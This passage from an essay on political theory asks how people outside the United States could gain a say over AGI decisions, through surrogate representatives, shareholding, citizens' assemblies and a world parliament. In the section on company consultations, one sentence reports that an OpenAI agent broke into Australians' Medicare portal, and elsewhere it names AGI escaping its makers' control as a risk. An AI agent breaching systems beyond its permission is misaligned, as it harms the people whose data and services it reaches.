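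Whately's *The Regulations Lately Made*, excerpted by Teaching American History, compares the colonists with the nine tenths of people in Britain who also could not vote. Manchester and Birmingham elected nobody, and women had no vote however much land they owned, but Parliament's laws bound them all. Whately argued that each member of the House of Commons had a duty to serve the whole nation, not just the place that chose him, so Parliament "virtually" represented every British subject. The Massachusetts lawyer James Otis replied that if Manchester had no representatives, it ought to have some. Parliament gave Manchester seats in 1832.

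The Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany gave a more useful answer in *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies*, because he accepted that virtual representation could work in Britain and explained why. A tax that oppressed a Manchester merchant would also oppress voters and members of Parliament, who owned the same kinds of property. The merchant could also buy land and become a voter. A colonist could vote only by moving to Britain, and a tax on colonists might cost English voters nothing. Such a tax could even be popular in England, because it would ease the burden on people there. Dulany admitted that harm to the colonies would eventually hurt Britain too, but he called this connection "a knot too infirm to be relied on" because he thought it too remote for most voters to notice.

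He also found a medieval precedent. When Edward III wanted help with the defence of Ireland, he summoned the English lords who owned land there and told women landowners to send deputies. Other people's representatives could consent to an ordinary tax on these women's behalf, but the women needed their own representatives to consent to a burden that fell on them in particular.

VoegelinView's *The True Sense of the People* describes Edmund Burke as the thinker usually associated with virtual representation. Burke also set limits on it, writing in 1792 that it required shared interests and sympathy and could not last without some actual representation as its basis.

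By Dulany's standard, people without a vote are safe only if voters cannot harm them without also harming themselves. The decision to build AGI comes closest to meeting this standard. If losing control of AGI would kill everyone, an American who wants to live has reason to demand precautions that would also protect Nigerians, though she may accept more risk than they would if she expects a larger share of the gains. Decisions about access do not meet the standard. The order of June 2026 might have been popular with American voters if it had cut off only foreigners. The conflict is even clearer over sharing the gains, because any money sent abroad would leave less for Americans.

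### Surrogates, claims, delegates and partial citizens

Modern theorists have proposed several ways to represent people who can't vote for their representative. In one, which the American political theorist Jane Mansbridge calls "surrogate representation", a legislator speaks for people outside her own district. One of Mansbridge's examples is Barney Frank, a gay congressman from Massachusetts who saw himself as representing gay people across the country. A representative from Houston, where many Nigerian immigrants live, could similarly speak for people in Lagos. Americans in other districts have some influence over a surrogate because they can donate to her campaign. Federal law bars foreigners from donating unless they are US permanent residents, so people in Lagos would depend on the representative's goodwill and on what her own voters would tolerate.

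Michael Saward, a British political theorist, treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience, which can accept or reject it. Anyone can make such a claim. The singer Bono said he represented many Africans who had no voice, while admitting that they had not asked him to. For Saward, such a claim is democratically legitimate if the people it concerns accept it over time, in conditions where they can judge it freely. An AI company that says it acts for humanity is making a representative claim, but people who have never heard of it can't have accepted it.

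Philippe Schmitter proposed in 1997 that neighbouring countries give each other two or three seats in their parliaments. According to Niesen's *Re-Inventing the Wheel*, these delegates could speak and obtain documents but not vote, and would give early warning of policies that might hurt people in their own countries. Jeremy Bentham had suggested in 1789 that the English and French legislatures exchange members to wear down national hatreds. By 1822 he thought a legislature could choose a few foreigners itself, without an exchange, and let them speak and propose motions, because people may have useful information even if they should have no power to decide.

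Joachim Blatter proposes that countries exchange seats in their parliaments, with voting rights for the delegates where appropriate. Scholars debate his scheme in GLOBALCIT's *Let me vote in your country*. A country that gives another five seats gets five in return, but delegates have fewer rights if the host parliament affects their citizens less. This suits France and Germany better than the United States and Ghana, because Congress affects Ghanaians far more than Ghana's parliament affects Americans, so Americans would gain little from the exchange. Bentham's later version avoids that problem, but it lets the host country choose the foreigners, and Congress might choose people who agree with it.

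Mathias Koenig-Archibugi's proposal for "fuzzy citizenship" goes furthest. It draws on fuzzy set theory, in which membership of a set can be partial. He suggests that people could be full citizens of their own country and partial citizens of others whose decisions affect them. If each of the roughly 7.9 billion people outside the US counted as one hundredth of an American citizen, for example, they would have about 19 per cent of the votes. American voters would still have a large majority, but candidates in close elections would have reason to consider the views of people in other countries, such as Nigeria.

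| Form | Who chooses the representative | Who can dismiss her | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate representation | Voters in her own district | The same voters | A full vote in the legislature |
| Representative claim | She chooses herself | Nobody, though people can reject the claim | Publicity and persuasion |
| Exchanged delegates (Schmitter) | The country that sends her | Presumably the same country | Speech and access to documents, but no vote |
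| Partial citizenship | Citizens and foreigners, with unequal weight | The same electorate | Whatever powers the office carries |

Partial citizenship is the only one of the four that gives outsiders a vote, and the least likely to happen. Under the US Constitution, the people of the states choose the House of Representatives, so letting foreigners elect members would require an amendment. Adding non-voting delegates would be much easier. The House already has six, from Washington DC, Puerto Rico and four smaller territories, who can introduce bills and vote in committee but not on final passage. But their record is discouraging. Puerto Ricans have voted for statehood in several referendums, and Congress has not granted it.

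Congress may also be the wrong place for a delegate, since companies make most of the decisions about AGI. If a Ghanaian delegate instead sat on one of the board committees that the September accord requires, with the right to speak and see documents, she would probably learn more, and sooner, than she would in the House, but she still could not block any decisions.

### What American law already allows

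Foreigners already have several ways to influence American decisions that don't depend on sympathetic legislators. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that proposes a regulation must usually let "interested persons" comment, wherever they live, and consider what they write. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. But the act exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which would cover much of what a government might do with AGI. The Export Control Reform Act goes further by exempting export rules from both the duty to take comments and the usual kind of judicial review. These rules determine which foreigners get advanced chips and models.

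Foreign governments and companies can also lobby, though they may not contribute to election campaigns. In most cases, their American lobbyists must register and disclose the work. Lobbying mainly helps those who can afford it. Japan can hire a Washington law firm for years, but a garment workers' union in Dhaka probably can't.

Foreigners can sue American companies in American courts, but it is hard to sue there over harm suffered abroad. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected a case by six Malians who said that traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. They had sued Nestlé's American subsidiary and Cargill under a 1789 statute that lets foreigners sue over violations of international law. The court held that general corporate decision-making in the United States was not enough of a connection to the country for the statute to apply. Under this ruling, a person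 in Nairobi harmed by an AGI could not rely on the statute just because executives in San Francisco had approved the system's release.

### The chip rule of January 2025

The best test of foreign comment so far is a rule that the Commerce Department issued on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most countries, including India, Switzerland, Poland and Portugal, faced caps on how many they could buy. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

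Nobody outside the government had a formal chance to comment before the rule became law. The department then invited comments for 120 days, until 15 May, the same day companies had to start complying with most of the rule. The European Commission objected on the first day because the rule had put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle group. Poland and other countries also complained, as did Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft, which wanted to sell chips or computing power abroad.

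On 13 May 2025, two days before comments closed, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason is close to what the Poles and others had been saying, so foreign objections may well have mattered. But some of America's richest companies also stood to gain from the withdrawal, and the new president was glad to discard his predecessor's policy, so nobody can tell from this case what foreigners would have achieved alone. Officials did not wait for the last formal comments, which suggests that the comments mattered less than diplomacy and lobbying.

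The withdrawal also gave foreigners no say over what came next. On the same day, without first asking for comments, the department warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules. Trump was in the Gulf that week announcing large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Countries with money to invest could negotiate for chips. The withdrawal freed poor countries from caps they had objected to, but it gave them no stronger claim to be heard next time.

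### Buying a voice

The most developed proposal for giving outsiders influence over an American AGI company is to sell them shares. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that one or more companies should build AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people all over the world. He calls this "basically the status quo", since foreigners can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, but he would take it further.

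In Bostrom's main example, a single American company sells shares to individuals, pension funds and governments, including rival governments. No country could hold more than perhaps 20 per cent. Anyone could buy class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares, with ten votes each, would be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Class C shares, with 1,000 votes each, might go to founders and other key parties. The United States would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake in the project would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

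One objection is that rich people would have most of the votes. Bostrom accepts that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. He compares the options by their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A nationalised American project scores about 0.96, even if every American has an equal stake, because non-Americans have none. He adds that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

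This is a reasonable argument against nationalisation, but the advantage is small and applies more to profits than to control. With Bostrom's illustrative numbers, one class C share would outvote 999 class A shares. He would like voting rights to be widely spread too, but the share structure doesn't guarantee it. Buying shares on behalf of the poor would also favour countries that are already rich. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds roughly $2 trillion for fewer than six million people, and Bangladesh has nothing comparable. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that influence should be proportional to what people have at stake. By that standard, a garment worker who may lose her only income should have more influence than a wealthy investor, but a share market would give her less.

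Even a rich shareholder could not overrule the host state. Under Bostrom's model, the US government could still block products, halt development and restrict sales to foreigners. A federal committee that reviews foreign investment can already limit foreigners' shareholdings, voting rights and access to information. *Open Global Investment*, a summary of the debate, lists the host government and the heads of the AI companies as controlling the project, with investors sharing in the benefits. The June order cut off Singaporeans and Qataris like everyone else, even though their countries' sovereign wealth funds had invested in Anthropic in 2025.

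Critics also doubt that Washington can credibly promise not to seize such a company. Bostrom points to investors' continuing demand for American bonds as a sign that they trust it to honour financial commitments. He also proposes a stronger safeguard, in which several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and the company's data centres would stop running unless enough of those countries kept sending a signal. Two thirds of them could then shut the project down if it violated their rights. The keys, rather than the shares, would give outsiders real power, but that power would belong to governments. Bostrom gives only a modest reason for the United States to agree, which is that rivals with a stake might be less hostile.

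### Campaign groups as proxies

People with neither shares nor lobbyists may have to rely on campaign groups. A human rights organisation in London could act on behalf of Indonesians by submitting comments, suing, or sending someone to speak to an American oversight committee.

*International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* (2024), a chapter in Fung and Gray's volume, identifies a difficulty with applying the all-affected principle strictly, which excludes people who have little at stake as well as including those who have a lot. A decision about Indonesian jobs may hardly affect a charity in London, so the charity should have no say in it unless it legitimately represents people the decision does affect. But such charities may have expertise and money that Indonesians need, and their donors may have helped to cause the problem.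 They may therefore have a duty to get involved, even though they would gain influence that nobody granted them.

A group that passes on other people's views still chooses whose views to pass on. If it pays local organisations to speak for themselves, it still influences what they say, because they learn what the funder likes to hear. For example, a group whose donors mostly fear that AGI will cause human extinction might look for Indonesians who want a pause and overlook a patient in Jakarta who hopes that AGI will cure her.

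Most such groups lack authorisation, because the people they speak for did not choose them. They are also not accountable to those people. Donors can stop funding a campaign they dislike, but an Indonesian it speaks for can at most complain. According to the chapter, aid organisations have set up complaints procedures, but these sometimes go unused because they require people to read and write.

Garment workers in Dhaka who belong to a trade union can elect its leaders and vote them out, so the union has a fair claim to speak for them about how AGI's gains are shared. It has a weaker claim to speak for the many workers who have not joined, and hardly any to speak for Bangladeshis in general.

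Bentham's distinction between information and power suggests that campaign groups without members should be able to inform a decision but not consent to it on other people's behalf. If such a group has evidence that a planned test could disable Indonesian ports, the company should listen whether or not anyone elected the group, because that doesn't affect the quality of the evidence. But if the group accepts the company's offer to pay for better port security, that doesn't mean Indonesians have agreed to the test.

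## Global citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

A mini-public is a group chosen by lot to resemble a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and gives a judgement. Larger, longer ones are usually called citizens' assemblies. A campaign group without members decides whose views to pass on, but a lottery removes that choice and gives every adult some chance of a seat, however poor or badly connected. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies and similar forums, counts more than 1,000 of them worldwide, but the first global assembly met only in 2021.

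### Who would get a seat?

Suppose organisers fill 100 seats by drawing people at random from a world population of about 8.2 billion. Americans would get about four seats on average, and they would have only a 1.4 per cent chance of getting none. Small countries do much worse. If a country has a fraction *p* of the world's people and there are *n* seats, its chance of getting none is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

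A country of five million, such as Costa Rica, has about 0.06 per cent of the world's population, so if 100 seats were filled by global lottery, it would have about a 94 per cent chance of getting none. With 1,000 seats, that chance would still be about 54 per cent. The Marshall Islands, with about 40,000 people, would have roughly one chance in 2,000 of getting a seat among 100.

A defender can answer that members sit as individuals, and that an equal chance for each person is fair even if many countries have no members. That seems right when everyone has about the same amount at stake, as with a risk of global catastrophe. When a decision mostly affects one small country, organisers could reserve seats for the people most affected, following Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule that influence should be proportional to stakes.

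One hundred people are also too few to settle a close question. If 55 per cent of humanity favoured a pause in building AGI and the rest opposed it, a random sample of 100 would have about a 13 per cent chance of containing a majority against the pause before deliberation began. With 1,000 people, the chance would be below one in a thousand. The organisers of the 2021 assembly hope to draw 1,000 places in future, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*.

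### From the lottery to the declaration

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis was the first worldwide test of the method. In *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) give a frank account of what went wrong, though they were not detached observers, since Nicole Curato chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees. They interviewed mainly disadvantaged members, so their findings may not describe everyone's experience.

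An algorithm chose 100 points on the map, weighted by population. Roughly as expected, 18 were in China, 18 in India and five in the United States. Only 49 countries were represented, and Haiti and the Pacific islands, among the places most exposed to climate change, had no members. But 70 of the members, according to Democracy International's *Global Assembly*, earned ten dollars a day or less, and people that poor would have hardly any votes in Bostrom's share market.

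Recruitment was less random. A local organisation near each point found four to six candidates, and a second lottery picked one of them, so that the whole group would match the world in age, gender, education and opinion on climate change. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and candidates, but some recruiters approached friends or colleagues because of pandemic lockdowns or because stopping strangers in the street was dangerous. In authoritarian countries, recruiters found it hard to invite random people to a political event. This would be a bigger problem for an assembly on AGI, because China would have about 18 seats and a government with a strategic interest in the result could steer recruiters towards loyal citizens.

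Members met online in groups of four to six, with English as the common language and interpreters for those who needed them. The quality of interpreting varied, which may have kept some members from expressing their views fully. Others lost their internet connection or electricity. A member could therefore add to the assembly's diversity while contributing little to its discussions.

Whoever briefs the members has a lot of influence. A committee of nine experts advised on the question, the witnesses and the reading material. The witnesses recorded their testimony in advance, so members had little chance to question them. The committee gave priority to measures that were possible within five years, and criticism of economic growth itself was rare. Nobody argued that climate change was not real, although 32 per cent of the members had said beforehand that they did not think it was a global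 crisis. Perhaps the evidence persuaded them, or perhaps they felt they had come to learn, since many members treated facilitators as teachers and each other as classmates. An assembly on AGI might reach a different judgement depending on whether it heard mostly from researchers who expect catastrophe or doctors who expect cures.

The members produced a People's Declaration after 68 hours of meetings over 11 weeks. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers considered steering the drafting towards coal and other fossil fuels, which they expected to be a major topic at COP26, that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. They decided not to interfere, which made the declaration more clearly the members' own work but less useful to negotiators.

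The assembly's clearest failure was in getting governments to take up its recommendations. Members presented their declaration on 1 November 2021, just after the Glasgow conference began, but governments had already done much of their negotiating by then. The UN secretary-general praised the assembly, but neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed its recommendations. Carnegie Endowment (2023) points out that a national assembly usually has a mandate from a politician or parliament, who then decides how to respond. The global organisers had not actively sought formal endorsement because they wanted to stay independent of powerful institutions, so nobody was obliged to respond. The share of members who expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference fell from about 70 per cent to just over half after the conference.

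A second global assembly met between January and March 2026, so the method is repeatable. Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* reports that 105 people from 60 countries and territories took part. Their subject was food and climate, and neither global assembly addressed any of the five decisions about AGI.

### What companies have asked the public

Most of the large consultations on AI itself have involved the companies that make it. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab have run deliberative polls, which survey a representative sample of people before and after briefings and small-group discussions. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers a forum on chatbots, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a later forum that Meta ran with Microsoft, Oracle and other companies. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's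 grant programme, discusses the OpenAI and Anthropic exercises in her opinion article *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026). The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that lists both companies as partners, runs a series called Global Dialogues and reviews it in *Democracy and AI* (2025).

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
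| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should treat users | None that Landemore mentions |
| OpenAI's "democratic inputs" grants, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to collect public opinion on AI | Prototypes |
| Anthropic's collective constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | An experimental model and one lasting principle |
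| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries | Hopes, fears and limits for AI | Some influence on models, by the organiser's own account |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | What AI agents may do for users | None in Meta's summary |

All of these exercises were about the second of the five decisions, which values and rules AI follows, and even there the results are modest. People in the industry-wide forum were wary of agents that handle medical or financial tasks, but became more open to them if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing from a person's language or location. This is useful advice for a product team, and academics and civil society groups vetted the briefings. But the companies did not promise to follow the advice, and participants considered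 agents mainly as users would, rather than as people affected by agents they don't use, such as the Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into.

Anthropic's exercise had the most direct effect. Researchers trained a model on principles that the public had helped to write, and found it less biased in some areas than the standard model. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Landemore presents the exercise as proof that a global consultation could work, but every participant was American, so it provides little evidence that people from different countries could agree on a text. She also points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from the model and a few outside experts. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer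 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, but the participants were self-selected and did not deliberate with each other.

Landemore thinks OpenAI's grants led to far less than a company with its reach could support. In 2025 the company did survey about 1,000 people worldwide on the document that sets out how its models should behave, and said it had changed the text where they disagreed with it.

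The Collective Intelligence Project says its evaluations influenced how companies tuned and released models in 2025. It does not name a release that a company stopped or delayed as a result, so the claim is hard to assess. It also found that 58 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, which complicates the case for using an assembly to keep people in charge.

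Other recent exercises were local or national. In October 2025, Stanford consulted 254 Americans about the proposals in Colorado's AI law (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). A month later, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland wrote 20 proposals on AI (EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) announces a collection of more than 80 such processes over five years, with over 200,000 participants.

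### The decisions nobody has handed over

None of the company exercises or global assemblies let participants help decide whether to build AGI or how its holders may use it against others. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, explain why company consultations are unlikely to do so. Whoever invites public input also chooses the questions, and a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars to build AGI will not readily ask whether it should. Lazar and Pascal argue that a democracy should ask that question first, and that input on anything else falls short of democratic control. Governments make the decisions about military use and have their own reasons for secrecy.

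Three proposals would go further. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the UN's new forum on AI, which first met in July 2026, to create "docking points" where officials would have to consider evidence from assemblies around the world. This would address the failure in Glasgow, but it would still depend on the American companies and officials who control AGI attending and listening.

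Landemore would start with AI companies because only they can question hundreds of millions of people in the same week. Their chatbots would ask users what AI should and should never do, and models would draft a global constitution from the answers. Participants in online deliberations, then national and global assemblies, would revise the draft. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and that models tend to understate the world's moral differences. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are not officially available in China, so the chatbot survey would miss a sixth of humanity.

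The most ambitious idea is to align AGI itself with the "will of humanity", which *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines as every person's considered preferences over possible futures. Konya and colleagues accept that these preferences conflict, but they do not choose a rule for combining them into a decision. A rule that counts everyone equally could produce different instructions for the same AGI than one that gives more weight to the worst off, so whoever picked the rule would be making much of the decision.

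### Why defer to people nobody chose?

John Dryzek, André Bächtiger and Karolina Milewicz proposed a global citizens' assembly in 2011, a decade before one existed. There are three main arguments for it. Global elections are hard to organise, but a lottery can seat Chinese citizens without China holding a competitive election. Members do not need donors or voters, so they can change their minds without losing their jobs. Some evidence also suggests that assemblies give more weight to the long term than elected politicians do, and Conway-Lamb and colleagues cite this as a reason to use them on climate. All three arguments apply to AGI, though the first depends on governments letting recruiters work freely.

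The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects, most fully in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), that giving a mini-public the power to decide would demand blind deference from everyone else. Applied to AGI, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A lottery makes the members resemble the rest of humanity when they arrive.
2. Weeks of evidence and discussion change their views, as deliberation should.
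3. Their final judgement may therefore differ from what most people think, and most people have not heard the reasons behind it.
4. People outside the assembly did not choose its members and cannot remove them.
5. If the judgement binds those people, they must obey others whose reasons they may not share and whom they cannot hold to account.

Supporters of assemblies often reply that the result shows what everyone would think if they had the same information. But suppose an assembly votes 60 to 40 to let an American company finish training an AGI. The engineer's brother in Nairobi learns what most people would probably conclude after deliberating, but not whether he would have been among the 40. He could also lose a vote in an ordinary democracy, but there he could have campaigned beforehand and could vote against the winners next time.

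A better reply is that outsiders already live with decisions by people they did not choose. The directors of AI companies do not resemble humanity, and many have money at stake. In his foreword to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, Dryzek asks critics to compare the 2021 assembly with the existing, very flawed ways for citizens to take part in global governance. That comparison favours an assembly over a company board. But being better than the alternatives does not give 100 strangers the right to rule, just as it does not give that right to the gentlest available hegemon.

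Lafont accepts mini-publics that help citizens contest official decisions, so her objection is to assemblies that rule. An assembly could, for example, publish its case against a planned training run, and the company would have to answer it. People who had not taken part could read both and judge for themselves, and their governments could take up the objection. If the company ignored it, independent reviewers like those a trust over AGI would need could suspend the run. Nobody would have to obey the assembly, which should also make it easier to accept for Americans, who would hold only about four of its 100 seats.

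*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that, for military uses, assemblies should help set the limits of emergency action in advance and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Members would not need to see secret plans to recommend that no government use AGI to disarm a country that has attacked nobody.

An assembly's advice can arrive too late, as it did in Glasgow. Recruiting members across dozens of countries takes months, and an AI company may release a new model in that time. A standing assembly with rotating members could respond faster. Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* reports that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly started in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. This support may help the assembly be heard at the UN, but it does not oblige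 an American company to reply.

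## A world parliament and the United Nations

If people everywhere elected a world parliament, they could vote its members out, which they cannot do with an assembly chosen by lot. A parliament could also, at least in theory, pass laws that an American AI company had to obey. No such parliament exists. The United Nations is an association of governments, so a woman in Lagos is represented there only by whoever governs Nigeria.

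### Cosmopolitan democracy

The political theorists David Held and Daniele Archibugi developed the best-known case for global democratic institutions, called "cosmopolitan democracy", in the 1990s. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), Held argues that national elections give people less control than they seem to, because decisions made in one country increasingly shape lives in others. He proposes several levels of democratic government, from town to world, with shared law protecting each person's basic rights against every level, including her own state. In *The Global Commonwealth of Citizens* (2008), Archibugi also wants democracy within states, between them and in global institutions. He rejects a world state and would let courts settle disputes about which level decides an issue.

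Held gives three tests for moving a decision to a higher level:

1. Extensiveness: how many people, in how many places, the problem significantly affects.
2. Intensity: how badly it affects them.
3. Comparative efficiency: whether governments at a lower level could deal with it adequately on their own.

A decision to build an AGI that could escape its makers' control passes all three tests, since the AGI could kill people everywhere and no country can protect itself alone. Using AGI to disarm other states also passes all three. A chatbot's tone fails the second test, so companies and national governments can settle it. Sharing the gains from AGI is a mixed case, because Bangladesh can tax what AI companies earn in Bangladesh but not most of what they earn elsewhere. Under these tests, not everyone gets a vote on everything, though people will still disagree about how intense an effect has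 to be.

### From an advisory assembly to an elected parliament

In "Toward Global Parliament" (2001), the legal scholars Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss proposed starting an elected world parliament without the UN. Twenty to thirty economically and geographically diverse countries could found it by treaty, and others could join later. It would be mostly advisory at first, but Falk and Strauss expected its influence to grow because no other global body could claim to be elected by the public.

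The fullest recent case comes from Leinen and Bummel (2024), in *A World Parliament*. Jo Leinen is a former member of the European Parliament, and Andreas Bummel runs Democracy Without Borders, which coordinates a campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly. The campaign's plan has roughly three stages:

1. National parliaments send some of their own members to an assembly that advises the UN.
2. Voters begin to elect the members directly, and the assembly gains powers as it becomes more democratic.
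3. Once voters elect all the members, it becomes a world parliament.

The United States could not veto the first stage, because Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly set up subsidiary bodies by a vote, and no country has a veto there. But amending the Charter to let a parliament pass binding laws would need the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States. A separate treaty would avoid that veto, but it would not bind countries that refused to sign.

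In *A World Parliament and the Transition from International Law to World Law*, Bummel argues that dealings between governments cannot deliver what the whole world needs, such as a stable climate, and that "world law" should replace international law. Supporters of world law usually understand it as binding people and companies directly. If it banned a dangerous kind of training run, a chief executive who broke the ban could be taken to court personally, even if her government approved.

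The European Parliament is the campaigners' favourite precedent. It began in 1952 as an assembly of national legislators with little power, held its first direct elections in 1979, and now shares in making most European Union law. This shows that the staged path can work but can take decades, which may be far too slow for AGI. European governments also wanted closer union, which the American government does not want.

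Over 1,800 members of parliament from 138 countries supported the campaign by December 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*. But the campaign asks for a general legislature, and most proposals for AI since 2025 have been narrower. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Neither proposal would give the public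 a vote.

Organisations of legislators seem to have come closest to applying the parliamentary idea to AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) brings together national parliaments. A motion from one of its committees, IPU (2026), welcomes a November 2025 declaration from Kuala Lumpur that makes 13 recommendations to parliaments on AI. Elsewhere the IPU warns that much of the world could remain "a consumer of AI systems over whose design and rules it has little say". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) draws its members from national parliaments, as a UN assembly would at first. *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (PACE, 2026) records that the Assembly has urged European states to sign a treaty on AI and human rights. The Assembly can put some pressure on governments but cannot make them sign.

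### What it could decide about AGI, and what it would need

A world parliament with real powers could require a licence to train any system above a set level of capability, or vote for a pause. It could forbid any government to use AGI to disarm a country that has attacked nobody. It could also tax the profits from AGI and divide the money among everyone on earth. To do any of this, it would need three things that the UN does not have for AI.

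An international body overseeing AGI would need inspectors. Training an advanced model currently takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, so inspectors could keep a register of advanced chips, visit the sites and examine records of large training runs. Their job would be harder than that of nuclear inspectors, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model, and better training methods may reduce the number of chips needed.

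It would also need access to computing facilities, to check what companies run on them and to test models itself. Even close allies currently depend on Washington for such access. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026.

Enforcement is the hardest requirement. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a country to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear commitments, but it cannot punish anyone. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. If a world parliament also had to rely on the Security Council, the United States could veto any action against itself. Countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines could enforce the parliament's decisions by refusing to sell, as long as American companies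 need those supplies. But Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a UN member, so its 23 million people might have no seats in a parliament that relied on them for enforcement.

An advisory assembly would need much less than a world parliament. It could question officials and company executives in public if they agreed to attend. Altman would not appear even before Australia's inquiry, and a UN assembly would have less leverage over him than the parliament of a country where he does business.

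### Four ways to count votes

Americans' influence would depend on how the parliament shares out votes. The table uses UN population estimates and International Monetary Fund figures for economic output, both for 2025, and includes Nigeria for comparison.

| Votes in proportion to | US share (%) | Nigeria's share (%) | What the formula treats as fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.2 | 2.9 | Each person counts equally |
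| States | 0.5 | 0.5 | Each of the 193 UN members counts equally |
| Square root of population | 2.3 | 1.9 | Each voter has an equal chance of swaying the result, if countries vote as blocs |
| Economic output | 26 | 0.2 | Those who produce more, and can pay more, decide more |

Allocating votes by population fits the cosmopolitan view best, but would give India and China about 35 per cent of the votes between them. Giving each state one vote protects small peoples from large ones, but represents individuals very unequally, since the 97 least populous members make up a majority of the General Assembly and have less than 4 per cent of the world's people.

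The square-root formula comes from the British scientist Lionel Penrose, who proposed it in 1946. Suppose each country's delegates vote together for whatever most of its voters want, and each of its *N* voters is equally likely to vote either way. One voter's chance of deciding the national result is then about

√(2 / (π*N*)).

In a country with 100 times as many voters, each voter has a tenth of the chance of swaying the country's delegation. Giving that delegation ten times the weight makes up for this, so a delegation's votes should rise with the square root of its country's population. The argument fails if delegates vote as individuals, as members of the European Parliament do. It also fails for countries without free elections, where no voter can sway the delegation.

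Weighting votes by economic output is the formula closest to existing practice in one respect, since rich countries hold most of the votes at the International Monetary Fund. The United States produces about 26 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, but about 15 per cent after adjusting for price differences between countries. If major decisions needed a three-quarters majority, the choice between these measures would determine whether the United States had a veto. The formula is also the hardest to defend for AGI, because the country that controlled AGI might soon produce most of the world's output and so gain most of the votes.

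No formula in the table gives Americans a majority, and none measures what people have at stake. An allied coalition would also have to choose voting weights, though for far fewer members.

### Despotism, autocrats and the missing public

Immanuel Kant wanted a league of free states to keep the peace, but in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he warned that a single world government would govern less effectively as it grew and become a "soulless despotism" before collapsing into anarchy. The Trump administration makes a similar argument about AI. Deccan Chronicle's *US Totally Rejects Global AI Governance* reports that Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, said in his New Delhi speech that centralising control in the name of safety increases the danger of "tyrannical control".

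Held and Archibugi can reply that they would divide power between levels, with courts to keep each level within its limits. Kant was warning about one power that overcomes the others and rules them all, and an American project with a decisive advantage would fit that description better than a parliament would. Still, inspectors who can enter any data centre in the world have a lot of power, and whoever captured the parliament would control them. The danger seems much smaller if the parliament can only stop other people's training runs than if it owns an AGI.

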